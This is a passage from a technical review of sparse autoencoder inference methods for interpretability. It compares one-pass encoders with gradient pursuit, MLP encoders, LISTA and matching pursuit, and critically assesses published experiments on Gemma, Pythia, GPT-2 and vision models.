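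The result also complicates the comparison between ITO and the encoders, because each point on the encoders' curve of loss recovered against L0 comes from a different SAE. At low L0, the best ITO result therefore combines a better dictionary with better inference. Comparing the two methods isolates the encoder's effect only when ITO uses the same SAE's dictionary at that SAE's own L0.

Even that comparison may be biased towards ITO. The team noted that SAE encoders produce many small activations that raise L0 but contribute little to reconstruction. Gradient pursuit rarely does this, since an atom it selects usually gets a large coefficient. At equal L0, the encoder therefore has fewer useful latents.

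The team looked at a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference in how interpretable their activations were under the two methods. For one latent in an SAE with an L0 of about 40, they plotted the encoder's activations against those from pursuit. The two agreed closely when the latent was strongly active but were barely correlated when it was weakly active. The team did not know if weak activations were mostly noise or if the methods detected weak features differently. They did not recommend ITO as a standard replacement for the encoder without a more detailed study of interpretability.

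### Better atoms or better coefficients?

A reader of the post doubted that ITO was any better at recognizing features. The reader thought ITO mostly relearned the encoder and gained its advantage from uninterpretable adjustments at low activation levels. To test this, the reader suggested setting every activation below a small threshold, perhaps 3, to zero for both methods and checking whether ITO still does better.

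The team answered with two controls that the post had left out. In one, an optimizer refitted the coefficients of the k atoms with the largest encoder outputs. In the other, the team kept the encoder's code and learned a scale to correct for shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both. If its advantage had come only from better coefficients, refitting the encoder's atoms should have matched it, so gradient pursuit must also have chosen better atoms.

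The dictionary of four atoms in three dimensions shows how this can happen. Its atoms are the three axes and d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Suppose the input is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2, 1, 0) and the encoder has tied weights, no offsets and TopK with k = 2.

| Method | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | (2, 0, 0, 1.73) | 2 |
| Encoder, best overall scale | (1.27, 0, 0, 1.10) | 0.55 |
| Encoder's atoms, refitted | (1.5, 0, 0, 0.87) | 0.5 |
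| Gradient pursuit, two atoms | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |

The encoder selects the absent d₄ because its score of 1.73 is higher than d₂'s score of 1. Pursuit picks d₁ first and subtracts its contribution, which lowers d₄'s score to 0.58 and leaves d₂'s at 1, so it picks d₂ next. Rescaling and refitting remove most of the encoder's error here, but removing the rest requires selecting different atoms. Pursuit can also choose wrongly. On d₁ + d₂, where the two atoms have equal coefficients, it picks d₄ first.

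In its reply, the team gave no figures for the controls and did not report the threshold test. The team argued that a threshold would make little difference to pursuit, because the atoms it selects tend to have large coefficients. They also argued that the objection applies to ordinary encoders, whose weak activations are likely to be uninteresting because a one-pass encoder has difficulty suppressing interference.

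The controls are good evidence that pursuit picks better atoms for reconstruction. It is harder to tell whether those atoms are more often features that the model represents, as the team acknowledged. In their reply, they also noted that, oddly, each new atom gradient pursuit picks is almost always nearly perpendicular to those already chosen. This happens because the residual contains little of the chosen atoms after each pick, so any atom similar to them gets a low score.

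This can be a disadvantage when related features occur together. Suppose that the atoms for "Christmas" and "December" have a dot product of 0.8, that both features are active with strength 1, and that an unrelated feature is active with strength 0.4. If pursuit picks "Christmas" first, the score of "December" falls from 1.8 to 0.36, so pursuit picks the unrelated feature next, with a score of 0.4. A tied-weight encoder with k = 2 would select a better support than pursuit, consisting of the two strongest features, "Christmas" and "December", although its coefficients would be wrong.

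### A smaller gain on newer SAEs

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the test on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They used dictionaries of several sizes from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, all with an L0 of about 60. On each input, they let gradient pursuit use exactly as many atoms as the encoder had used. Gradient pursuit reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%.

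Engels and colleagues tested which kind of error pursuit removes. They fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error vector from the activation x, and added its prediction to the reconstruction. They call the part the map predicts linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0. A weak encoder was one possible source of this error, but pursuit left it almost unchanged.

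Engels and colleagues suggest that pursuit mainly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. They report that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but this is weak evidence of shrinkage because even a reconstruction with the best possible scale is shorter than its target. If it leaves 19% of the squared length unexplained, it is 10% shorter. They did not run DeepMind's two controls, which would have directly measured how much of the gain came from scale and how much from the choice of atoms.

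Several factors likely explain why the gain was much smaller than in the DeepMind experiments. JumpReLU avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, and its threshold removes the small activations that put the older encoders at a disadvantage. Because L0 was matched on each input, pursuit also could not gain by using more atoms on some inputs and fewer on others. The two studies also used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable.

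The 3 to 5% is still a lower bound, since a better solver might find codes that gradient pursuit misses. But it suggests that most of the error in these SAEs would remain even with a better encoder. In experiments with known features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise found that running FISTA on an SAE's frozen dictionary did not close the gap.

### One encoder, several faults

Reconstruction is only one reason to replace an encoder. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that amortized inference also causes several familiar faults in SAE latents:

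- Dead latents almost never activate.
- Dense latents activate on a large share of inputs.
- Feature splitting divides one concept among several latents.
- Feature absorption leaves a general latent silent where a more specific one is active. A latent for animals might fail to fire on "dog", for example, because the latent for dogs already covers it.

Researchers usually treat these as separate training problems. Sun and colleagues observe that they trade off against each other and that increasing sparsity typically makes several of them worse. They attribute this to the shared encoder, which must handle common and rare features with the same function and the same overall sparsity setting. An encoder that is best on average can then perform badly on particular inputs.

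Sun and colleagues followed SAEs through training and measured splitting as the rise in F1 when a classifier for a concept can use two latents instead of one. According to the Paper Notes website's summary of their paper, one standard SAE with a strong sparsity penalty had 35% dead latents, a splitting score of 0.50 and an absorption rate of 0.92 late in training. TopK SAEs had fewer dense latents, but their splitting and absorption still tended to rise with sparsity.

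To test whether the encoder was responsible, Sun and colleagues kept the decoder of each trained SAE fixed and compared its ordinary encoder with two other ways of computing codes. Semi-amortized inference starts from the encoder's code and improves it with a few ISTA steps. Non-amortized inference runs ISTA from an all-zero code. They adjusted λ so that the methods activated similar numbers of latents. The table gives some of the results for two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and includes LocA-SAE, the paper's proposed new architecture.

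| SAE and inference | Normalized error | Dead latents | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK, encoder | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK, semi-amortized | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU, encoder | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU, semi-amortized | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

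These are large improvements, but the Pythia baseline looks broken. Its normalized error is above 1, which is worse than outputting a constant, and a properly trained TopK SAE should do far better. The encoder may have received activations on the wrong scale, for example, and a few ISTA steps could largely correct for that. The poor baseline could also explain much of the fall in dead latents, because ISTA activates an atom whenever its dot product with the residual exceeds λ, and a very large residual makes this more likely. Activating an atom that was dead throughout training also does not necessarily add a meaningful feature, since the atom may have learned nothing.

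The Gemma baseline is more believable. Its normalized error fell by about a third, while its absorption rate fell from 0.92 to zero. The drop in absorption is surprising because absorption can be a property of the dictionary, and better inference should then preserve it. Suppose that "dog" never occurs without "animal", the two features are perpendicular, and the SAE has learned one atom for "animal" and another that points halfway between the two features. The second atom alone reconstructs a dog perfectly, so an exact solver of the sparse coding objective will leave the "animal" latent at zero, just as the encoder does. Either the absorption in this SAE came almost entirely from its encoder, or the measure is affected by something else that changed with the codes.

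On a BatchTopK SAE, five ISTA steps gave a normalized error of 0.477, no dead latents and an absorption rate of 0.110. Fifty steps reduced the error to 0.046, but absorption rose slightly to 0.121. If the amortization gap caused absorption, a tenfold reduction in error should have reduced it. Sun and colleagues also found that the average gap could shrink during training while the faults got worse, which they take as evidence that a better average objective does not ensure interpretable latents. The size of the gap is therefore a poor predictor of these faults, which weakens the case that amortization is their common cause.

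Other results from the same paper are more mixed, according to Vafaii and colleagues. Refinement improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs but barely changed their scores on probing tests. Non-amortized ISTA increased splitting in a TopK SAE on Gemma and increased dead latents in a standard SAE on Pythia. Some results improved on Pythia-160M, where probes became more selective and scores were generally higher on intervention tests, which edit latents and measure the effect. So more optimization reliably improved reconstruction, but its effect on the latents depended on the model, the SAE and the test.

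### A grouped encoder

Sun and colleagues propose the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE) as a compromise between using one shared encoder and optimizing every code separately, which takes more computation. It still computes each code in one pass, but divides the latents into eight groups, each with its own encoder and TopK limit. All groups share one decoder.

The grouping starts from an ordinary trained SAE. For each latent j, the method scales all inputs that activate it to length one and computes their mean μ_j. The latent's angular variance is

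AVar_j = 1 − ‖μ_j‖.

If a latent fires only on inputs that point in nearly the same direction, its angular variance is close to zero. Sun and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the latent responds to several unrelated concepts. They sort the latents by angular variance, split them into groups, copy the original encoder's weights into the group encoders and continue training. In one configuration, the groups are limited to 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 active latents, for a total of 26.

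Angular variance is a rough guide to whether a latent has one meaning, because it also reflects how varied the latent's contexts are. For example, a latent could track French text perfectly and fire on inputs about any subject. If each of those inputs contains 50 perpendicular features of equal strength, and the 49 besides French vary widely, the mean of the input directions has a length of about 1/√50, or 0.14. The angular variance is then 0.86, although the latent has only one meaning.

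The separate encoders also change less than their name suggests. An ordinary SAE already has a separate encoder row for each latent. If each group encoder scores only its own latents, stacking the eight weight matrices gives one ordinary encoder matrix. The changes are then the separate TopK limits and the additional training. LocA-SAE still scores each latent with one linear projection, so it cannot subtract interference from other active features as ISTA does.

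On Pythia, LocA-SAE had no dead latents and the lowest splitting and absorption in the table, but its normalized error was about five times that of semi-amortized inference. Reducing these faults therefore did not require a more accurate code. Because LocA-SAE also receives extra training and has different sparsity limits, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of its grouped encoder. Giving the original SAE the same extra training, or assigning latents to the eight groups at random, would have been a useful control.

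### Vectors that the encoder never saw

ITO has a clearer advantage when the input is not an ordinary activation vector. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to make one is to take pairs of prompts, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not, and average the differences between their activations:

v = average of (x₊ − x₋).

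Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show why passing v through an SAE and reading off its features gives misleading results, even though v lies in the same space as the activations. They used 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, to make a steering vector for layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They then passed this vector and a vector of zeros through a Gemma Scope SAE.

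| Latent | Activation, steering vector | Activation, zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Four of the five strongest latents were the same for the steering vector and the zero vector, with nearly equal activations. The zero vector contains no features, so its activations come entirely from the encoder's offsets. The steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation vector, so it contributed little to the scores compared with the offsets.

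Lengthening the vector v does not solve the problem, because subtracting x₋ from x₊ removes a component that scaling cannot restore. Ordinary activations share this component whatever the text is about, and the encoder's offsets compensate for it. Latent 4888, for example, has a large positive offset because ordinary activations point strongly away from its encoder direction. Without the shared component, the offset activates the latent.

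Pursuit avoids this problem because it uses only the atoms, without the encoder's offsets. When the input is zero, every dot product is zero, so the code is zero too. Mayne and colleagues credit two earlier methods with overcoming the mismatch in this way. One is DeepMind's gradient pursuit. The other, by Kharlapenko and colleagues, is for task vectors, which steer a model towards a task such as translating English into Spanish. Task vectors reconstructed by an SAE had performed much worse than the originals, so Kharlapenko and colleagues started from the encoder's code and refined its coefficients by optimization.

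Neither fix deals with negative coefficients. A difference between two activations should contain features that became weaker as well as ones that became stronger. Among the latents active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, but an SAE can only give them a coefficient of zero. It can then represent their effect with a different latent. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector pointed away from its direction. Latent 3517 rarely fired on either kind of prompt, but its direction is almost opposite to that of 14004 (cosine similarity −0.82), so the SAE activated it on the steering vector.

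Nonnegative pursuit would make the same mistake. If the vector were −d for some atom d, and the dictionary contained another atom whose dot product with d was −0.82, pursuit would select that other atom with a coefficient of 0.82. Allowing negative coefficients would give the right answer in this case. But when a dictionary has many nearly opposite atoms, reconstruction error alone may not be enough to tell whether a vector adds one feature or removes another.

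Mayne and colleagues propose encoding x₊ and x₋ separately and subtracting the codes. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the difference can have negative entries. But the result includes the SAE's errors on two inputs instead of one.

The DeepMind team had already tried something similar on GPT-2 XL, with mixed results. Their steering vector was the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and on the same sentence with "do not" added. When they used the difference between the SAE's reconstructions of those activations instead, the vector was notably worse at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. A vector built from only the ten strongest latents on the positive prompt improved drastically when they also subtracted three to five latents active only on the negative prompt. They could interpret the first three of these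 latents but could not explain why subtracting them helped so much.

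## Encoders with hidden layers

An encoder can correct for interference without running an iterative algorithm. The simplest way is to put one or more hidden layers between the activation vector and the code, which makes the encoder a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The decoder can stay linear, so every latent still has an atom.

### What a hidden layer adds

With one hidden layer, the encoder computes

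z = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and h = σ(W₂z + b₂).

A latent's score is now a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, and each hidden unit contributes only when its own score is positive. If A is the set of contributing units, the latent's score rises fastest along the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the units j in A, where wⱼ is the unit's row of W₁ and vⱼ is its weight in the latent's score. This direction changes with the input because A does. Explaining away requires such a change, which a single projection can't provide. The rank theorem also no longer applies, because a latent's score on two features together may not equal the sum of its scores on each alone.

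The four-atom dictionary consists of the three axes and d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, and no standard one-pass encoder with separate thresholds can reliably detect d₄ in it. An encoder with one hidden layer can do so if at most two features are active and d₄ always has a coefficient of 1 when present, because it can do the same calculation as the hand-built round of LISTA feedback. The fourth latent is then correct no matter how strong the axis features are.

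A second hidden layer removes the restriction on d₄'s coefficient. When at most two features are active, only d₄ contributes to the smallest coordinate, m = min(x₁, x₂, x₃). The encoder can therefore recover every such nonnegative code exactly by setting h₄ = √3·m and hᵢ = xᵢ − m for the axes. Two layers of ReLUs can compute m by applying min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b) twice.

Large dictionaries have no such formula, so training has to find the weights. A wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, but Mencattini and colleagues point out that the amortization gap closes only if the encoder is also trained well enough.

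### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 features active on each input. Each input has a unique code in principle, because two different codes differ on at most 6 features, and any 6 random feature directions in 8 dimensions are linearly independent. The main measure was the MCC between learned and true codes.

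The true coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, so about half were negative, and a ReLU can't output negative values. A code with every positive coefficient right and zeros elsewhere would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the true code. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the scores.

The experiments covered three settings, which separate the task of inferring codes from that of learning a dictionary.

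When the true codes were known, the encoders trained directly on them, so only the SAE encoder and the MLP could be compared. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE's. This is the most direct evidence that the form of the SAE encoder limits its accuracy, because an incorrect dictionary can't explain the difference. The MLPs needed fewer training steps but more computation per step. MLPs of different widths all overtook the SAE's final score after about the same total computation.

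When the true dictionary is known, the encoders train to reconstruct the input with the correct atoms. MLPs with 32 and 256 hidden units ended with similar scores, nearly 10% above the SAE's. Inference-time optimization, starting from the SAE's codes, scored highest.

O'Neill and colleagues tested the case where neither the codes nor the dictionary is known, which is the situation with a real language model. They used 2,048 samples, half of them for training, and ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps per run. The SAE, the MLP and inference-time optimization with the SAE's dictionary inferred the codes about equally well, with the MLP slightly ahead. Sparse coding, which optimizes the codes and learns its own dictionary, scored more than 10% higher. The MLP and sparse coding both recovered the dictionary about 10% better than the SAE.

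In the realistic setting, the MLP learned better atoms but hardly better codes. Overfitting is a possible reason, because an encoder with 256 hidden units has about 6,000 weights and was trained on only 1,024 samples. Sparse coding avoids this problem because it runs a new optimization for each test input. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the numbers of features, dimensions and active features, sparse coding beat the SAE in almost every case, especially where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. The MLP and the SAE performed about equally well.

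Even these results probably understate what sparse coding can do. O'Neill and colleagues tested a standard dictionary learning program that solves the L1 problem by least angle regression, an efficient exact method. It generally did better than their own SAEs, MLPs and sparse coding on reconstruction, codes and dictionary. Their inference-time optimization also used plain gradient steps instead of a pursuit algorithm.

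### Larger data and the price of the hidden layer

The larger experiment had 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 active and 500,000 training samples. The MLPs' advantage was slightly bigger than before, and those with 256, 512 and 1,024 hidden units all overtook the SAE after about 3 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations of training. The narrowest had barely more hidden units than input dimensions, so the encoder did not need a separate hidden unit for each feature.

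O'Neill and colleagues ran this larger test only with the true codes known. It shows that the limit of one-pass encoders persists at a larger size, but not that an MLP would learn better codes at that size when the true codes are unknown.

The extra computation needed for these gains, which they describe as minimal, depends heavily on the width of the hidden layer. In the small problem, the SAE encoder needs 128 multiply-adds per input, while the MLP with 1,024 hidden units needs 24,576, or 192 times as many. In the larger problem, the ratio is about 1.5 for 256 hidden units and 6 for 1,024. The MLP also needs the extra computation after training, for every activation vector it processes.

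### Common and rare features

In the experiments so far, every feature was equally common. O'Neill and colleagues repeated them with a Zipf distribution, in which a feature's weight is inversely proportional to its rank. Higher-ranked features were active more often and had larger coefficients.

| Setting | MCC, equal frequencies | MCC, Zipfian |
|---|---|---|
| Codes known, MLP | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
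| Dictionary known, highest scores | about 0.75 | about 0.85 |
| Neither known, all methods | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

Unequal feature frequencies improved results when the codes or the dictionary were known, perhaps because an encoder can resolve an ambiguous input in favour of the more common feature. They worsened results when the dictionary had to be learned. A rare, weak feature adds little to the reconstruction error, so training does little to correct its atom, but MCC weights all atoms equally. Sparse coding still scored highest in this setting, but by a smaller margin, and its dictionary scores fluctuated more during training. Feature frequencies also vary widely in language models, so the smaller margin is probably the better guide to how the methods compare there.

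### The test on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues trained three models on the 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small to test whether stronger encoders produce interpretable latents. Each model had 16,896 latents and trained on 406 million tokens of web text. The first was a standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, the second had an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units, and the third used a version of the locally competitive algorithm (LCA) with 100 inference steps per batch.

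GPT-4o wrote short explanations of 500 randomly chosen latents from each method. For each latent, it saw the ten tokens that activated the latent most strongly and the output tokens that the latent made more or less likely. A second instance of GPT-4o then used the explanation to judge which of at least ten new examples would activate the latent, and its judgments were scored by F1.

| | SAE | MLP encoder | LCA |
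|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | about 18.6 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median interpretability F1 | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The MLP reconstructed better than the SAE while using fewer active latents, and its latents scored much higher on interpretability. This is evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder must produce less interpretable latents. It does not address the separate objection that such an encoder may find features the model does not use.

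### How much the GPT-2 scores show

The LCA result is weak evidence about iterative inference. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they had not optimized their LCA implementation for this scale, and they attribute its low score to poor training. None of its coefficients was exactly zero, although the algorithm's threshold normally produces exact zeros. The L0 in the table counts only values above 0.00001. LCA's higher reconstruction error is hard to compare with the other methods' errors because its codes were much sparser.

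The MLP had twice as many dead latents as the SAE, which could have raised the MLP's score if those latents would have been harder to explain than the rest. This probably does not account for the whole difference. If the medians cover only live latents, counting every dead latent as an F1 of zero would lower the MLP's median to the 36th percentile of its live latents. That is likely still above the SAE's 0.6, because O'Neill and colleagues report that the MLP's scores were tightly clustered.

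The F1 scores are harder to interpret. With five activating examples and five others, a judge that answered "yes" every time would get an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the medians for the SAE and the LCA. Either most of their explanations were nearly useless or the judge tended to answer "no". The significance test also has a reported Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856, but this statistic can't exceed 1,499 with 500 scores for each of three methods. The test may have included several observations per latent, or the figure may be a mistake.

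All the explanations came from the strongest activations, where a latent is usually easiest to describe. The published examples suggest that the MLP's scores may also have benefited from latents that track single common words, which are easy to explain and predict. One MLP latent with a perfect score fires on "than" in comparisons, and another with an F1 of 0.90 fires on "to" before a verb of purpose. Three selected examples can't show that the MLP had more of these latents, but this would have been worth checking.

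A high score also doesn't prove that training found real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* froze the encoder or decoder of SAEs at random values, or allowed the decoder to change only a little, and still got interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly note that approximating sparse coding more closely does not establish that the resulting codes are the intended features.

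Size is another uncontrolled difference. The MLP encoder needs about 149 million multiply-adds per input, roughly as many as six steps of ISTA, while the SAE's encoder needs 13 million. Counting the decoder, the MLP model has six times as many weights as the SAE. An SAE with that many weights, or about 105,000 latents, would have been a useful comparison.

O'Neill and colleagues did not test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, and a hidden layer may help these newer designs less. Gradient pursuit removed only 3 to 5% of the unexplained variance in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. Other designs can have more room for improvement. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests compressed dictionaries on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. With only seven learned values per atom, replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit raised the share of prediction loss recovered by 0.073 and 0.118, respectively. The gap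 was largest for the most compressed dictionaries.

### Later tests

Two later studies of deeper encoders with TopK-style selection found better reconstruction, but no interpretability advantage like the one reported on GPT-2. Neither study repeated the original design, in which only the encoder has a hidden layer.

Armaan Abraham (2025), in *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, added hidden layers to both the encoder and the decoder. The SAEs had 24,576 latents with k = 128 and trained on GPT-2 Small's layer 8 activations for 7.5 billion tokens. One version had a hidden layer of 1,536 units on each side, and another had two, of 1,536 and 3,072 units. The deep SAEs' latents scored about as well as those of an ordinary SAE when a language model had to predict which words would activate them, and slightly higher when it had to predict whether a passage would activate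 them at all.

Deeper SAEs again had more dead latents, and the scoring program leaves these out, so Abraham does not claim that depth improves interpretability. The dead latents may be a fixable training problem. A commenter who stacked five TopK layers on a very small language model reduced them to about 3% by lowering the learning rate. The stacked layers improved reconstruction about as much as making both the dictionary and k five times larger, which again shows the need to compare models of equal size.

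Hidden layers also make it harder to trace how the language model computes a feature. With an ordinary SAE, a researcher can follow a latent's score back through one encoder direction, but with an MLP that direction depends on the input. With Abraham's nonlinear decoder, a latent also no longer adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction. The latents of the MLP encoder on GPT-2 still add fixed directions, so they remain usable for steering.

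The other study isolates the encoder's effect better. Nelson and colleagues started from a TopK SAE, allowed negative coefficients, and added a penalty that pushes atoms that are active together towards being perpendicular. They then replaced the one-pass encoder with five rounds of LISTA-style feedback and changed nothing else. They trained each version several times and measured stability between two runs as the number of latents active in both on the same input, divided by the number active in either.

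On synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the deeper encoder reduced reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001 and raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.997. Orthogonal matching pursuit on the dictionaries learned with the one-pass encoder already gave an overlap of 0.913, so that encoder was the main obstacle.

On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the picture was different.

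| | TopK | Modified SAE, one pass | Modified SAE, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.179 | 0.148 |
| Overlap between runs | 0.398 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.293 |

The five-round encoder had the lowest error but the least stable codes, and the same happened on a vision model. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the encoder rather than to its form. Sparse probing results did not change meaningfully. The last row measures how well zeroing latents removes a misleading association from a classifier, and the deeper encoder did worst on it. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test favours TopK because zero clearly means "absent" only when coefficients can't be negative. That may explain TopK's lead, but not the drop from 0.348 to 0.293,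 since the SAEs with those two scores both allow negative coefficients.

O'Neill and colleagues' synthetic tests and these later ones all evaluated encoders on the same kind of data used to train them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that trained encoders do worse when features appear in new combinations, because they rely on which features occurred together during training. A hidden layer could make this worse by letting an encoder learn more of these patterns.

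## Learning the dictionary with iterative inference

Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE can correct its codes but not its dictionary, which was learned with the old encoder. Several groups have therefore used iterative inference from the start of training, hoping that better codes will produce better atoms.

### How codes shape the atoms

Suppose that an input x has the code h and leaves the residual r = x − Dh. With the code held fixed, a gradient step on the reconstruction error ½‖r‖² changes each atom by

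dᵢ ← dᵢ + ηhᵢr,

where η is the learning rate. An inactive atom stays where it is. An active atom moves towards the part of the input that is still missing, in proportion to its coefficient. The code therefore decides which atoms learn from an input, even when it contains the wrong ones.

The earlier four-atom dictionary contains the three axes and d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Given the input d₁ + d₂, a tied-weight TopK encoder with k = 2 can select d₁ and d₄, which is absent from the input. This leaves the residual (−0.67, 0.33, −0.67), and d₂ gets no update even though it is present. With η = 0.1, the update rotates d₄ towards d₂, and their dot product rises from 0.58 to 0.66 after d₄ is rescaled to length one. All four atoms were correct before this update, and the correct code would have left a residual of zero and moved none of them. Other inputs push the atoms in other directions, but the errors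 are not guaranteed to cancel.

Vafaii and colleagues point out that the dictionary also affects inference, because it determines which explanations of an input are available. Classical methods such as K-SVD therefore alternate between inferring the sparse codes and updating the dictionary.

### Matching pursuit as the encoder

Costa and colleagues use matching pursuit inside the training loop. Matching pursuit picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution. The encoder has no weights of its own because it uses the atoms to compute scores. Their small-scale experiments used images of handwritten digits, and a longer companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), extends the work to hierarchies of features and to large vision models.

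They argue that a one-pass encoder favours dictionaries whose atoms are nearly perpendicular, because one-pass recovery is reliable only when atoms overlap little. The update rule above shows how training could produce this bias. Suppose two atoms, d₁ and d₂, have a dot product of 0.8, and the input is d₁ alone. A tied-weight encoder that keeps every positive score outputs 1 for the first latent and 0.8 for the second. The residual is then −0.8d₂, so the next gradient step pushes d₁ away from d₂, even though both atoms were already correct. Matching pursuit selects only d₁, which leaves a residual of zero, so the dictionary does not change. Separate encoder weights can reduce this interference but cannot eliminate it in superposition.

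Costa and colleagues measured overlap with the Babel function,

μ₁(s) = the largest total of |dᵢ·dⱼ| between one atom j and any s other atoms i.

On the digits, with 1,000 atoms and 10 picks per image, the matching pursuit SAE learned a dictionary whose atoms overlapped more than those of any of the four one-pass SAEs, but the atoms it picked for the same image overlapped less than the ones they picked. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same pattern for vision models.

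The first finding supports the claim about one-pass encoders. However, nobody knows how much the true features of these images overlap, so the dictionary whose atoms overlap more may or may not be better. The second finding is weaker evidence because matching pursuit avoids picking similar atoms with almost any dictionary.

### Features in a hierarchy

The longer paper's main argument concerns hierarchies of concepts, such as "animal" with "dog" and "cat" below it. The paper calls a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever atoms i and j belong to different levels of the hierarchy, though atoms on the same level may overlap. Earlier work on language models had found a similar arrangement, with parent and child concepts in perpendicular directions.

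Matching pursuit suits this arrangement because the residual is always perpendicular to the atom just picked. If the first atom accounts for "animal", the next one tends to explain something else about the input. This is not guaranteed, because the next atom need not be perpendicular to the last one, but in the experiments the residual usually stayed close to perpendicular to all the atoms picked so far.

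The synthetic test had 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven were at the top level, and three of these had three children each. A child could be active only when its parent was active and its siblings were not. Active features had coefficients of about 1.5. The experimenters varied the overlap among features on the same level.

When all features were perpendicular, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, meaning that their atoms for child features also contained part of the parent's direction. The Matryoshka SAE avoided this in some runs but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true features did not have. The matching pursuit SAE recovered the dictionary and codes exactly. It also did well when siblings had a correlation of 0.3. At 0.6 its solution was a compromise, and at 0.9 it kept the levels separate but got the overlaps between siblings wrong.

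This result is weak evidence about the limits of one-pass encoders. The 20 features are perpendicular in 20 dimensions, so there is no superposition, and a ReLU encoder whose weights equal the true atoms would recover every code. The one-pass SAEs failed because they learned the wrong dictionary during training.

The stopping rule may have helped the matching pursuit SAE. The other SAEs trained towards a fixed average of 1.36 active latents, while this one kept picking atoms until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the set of picked atoms stopped changing. If it had learned one merged atom pointing halfway between a parent and a child, that atom alone would typically have left a residual of about 0.25, five times the threshold, because the two coefficients vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. The rule therefore pushed the SAE to represent parent and child separately.

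### Vision models

On the final layers of four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer), the matching pursuit SAE explained more variance than one-pass SAEs at the same sparsity. Its reconstructions also kept improving when it made more picks than in training, whereas a TopK SAE's reconstructions could get worse as k increased.

CLIP represents images and captions in one shared space, so we can test whether a latent responds to both. A latent's modality score is its mean activation on images divided by the sum of its mean activations on images and on captions. Most latents of one-pass SAEs scored near 0 or 1, meaning they responded almost only to one kind of input. Many latents of the matching pursuit SAE scored in between. *From Flat to Hierarchical* interprets these as concepts shared by text and images, which become visible once earlier steps have removed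 what is specific to each. But a score near one half could also come from an atom that corrects leftover errors in both kinds of input without representing any single concept.

### The same encoder on a language model

In December 2025, Chanin trained matching pursuit SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens. According to a summary by Vafaii and colleagues, whose team includes Chanin, these SAEs reconstructed activations better but did worse on sparse probing and took much longer to train.

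Chanin compared these SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels, with about 85 and 265 active latents. The matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance at both levels and had no dead latents, even without an extra loss term to prevent them. But they scored clearly below the others on sparse probing, whether the classifier used one latent or 16. They also did much worse on SAEBench's absorption test, which is surprising for a method meant to handle hierarchies.

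Chanin attributes both the good reconstruction and the poor latents to absorption, which improves reconstruction by replacing two picks with one merged atom. On this view, a more flexible encoder is better at finding such replacements.

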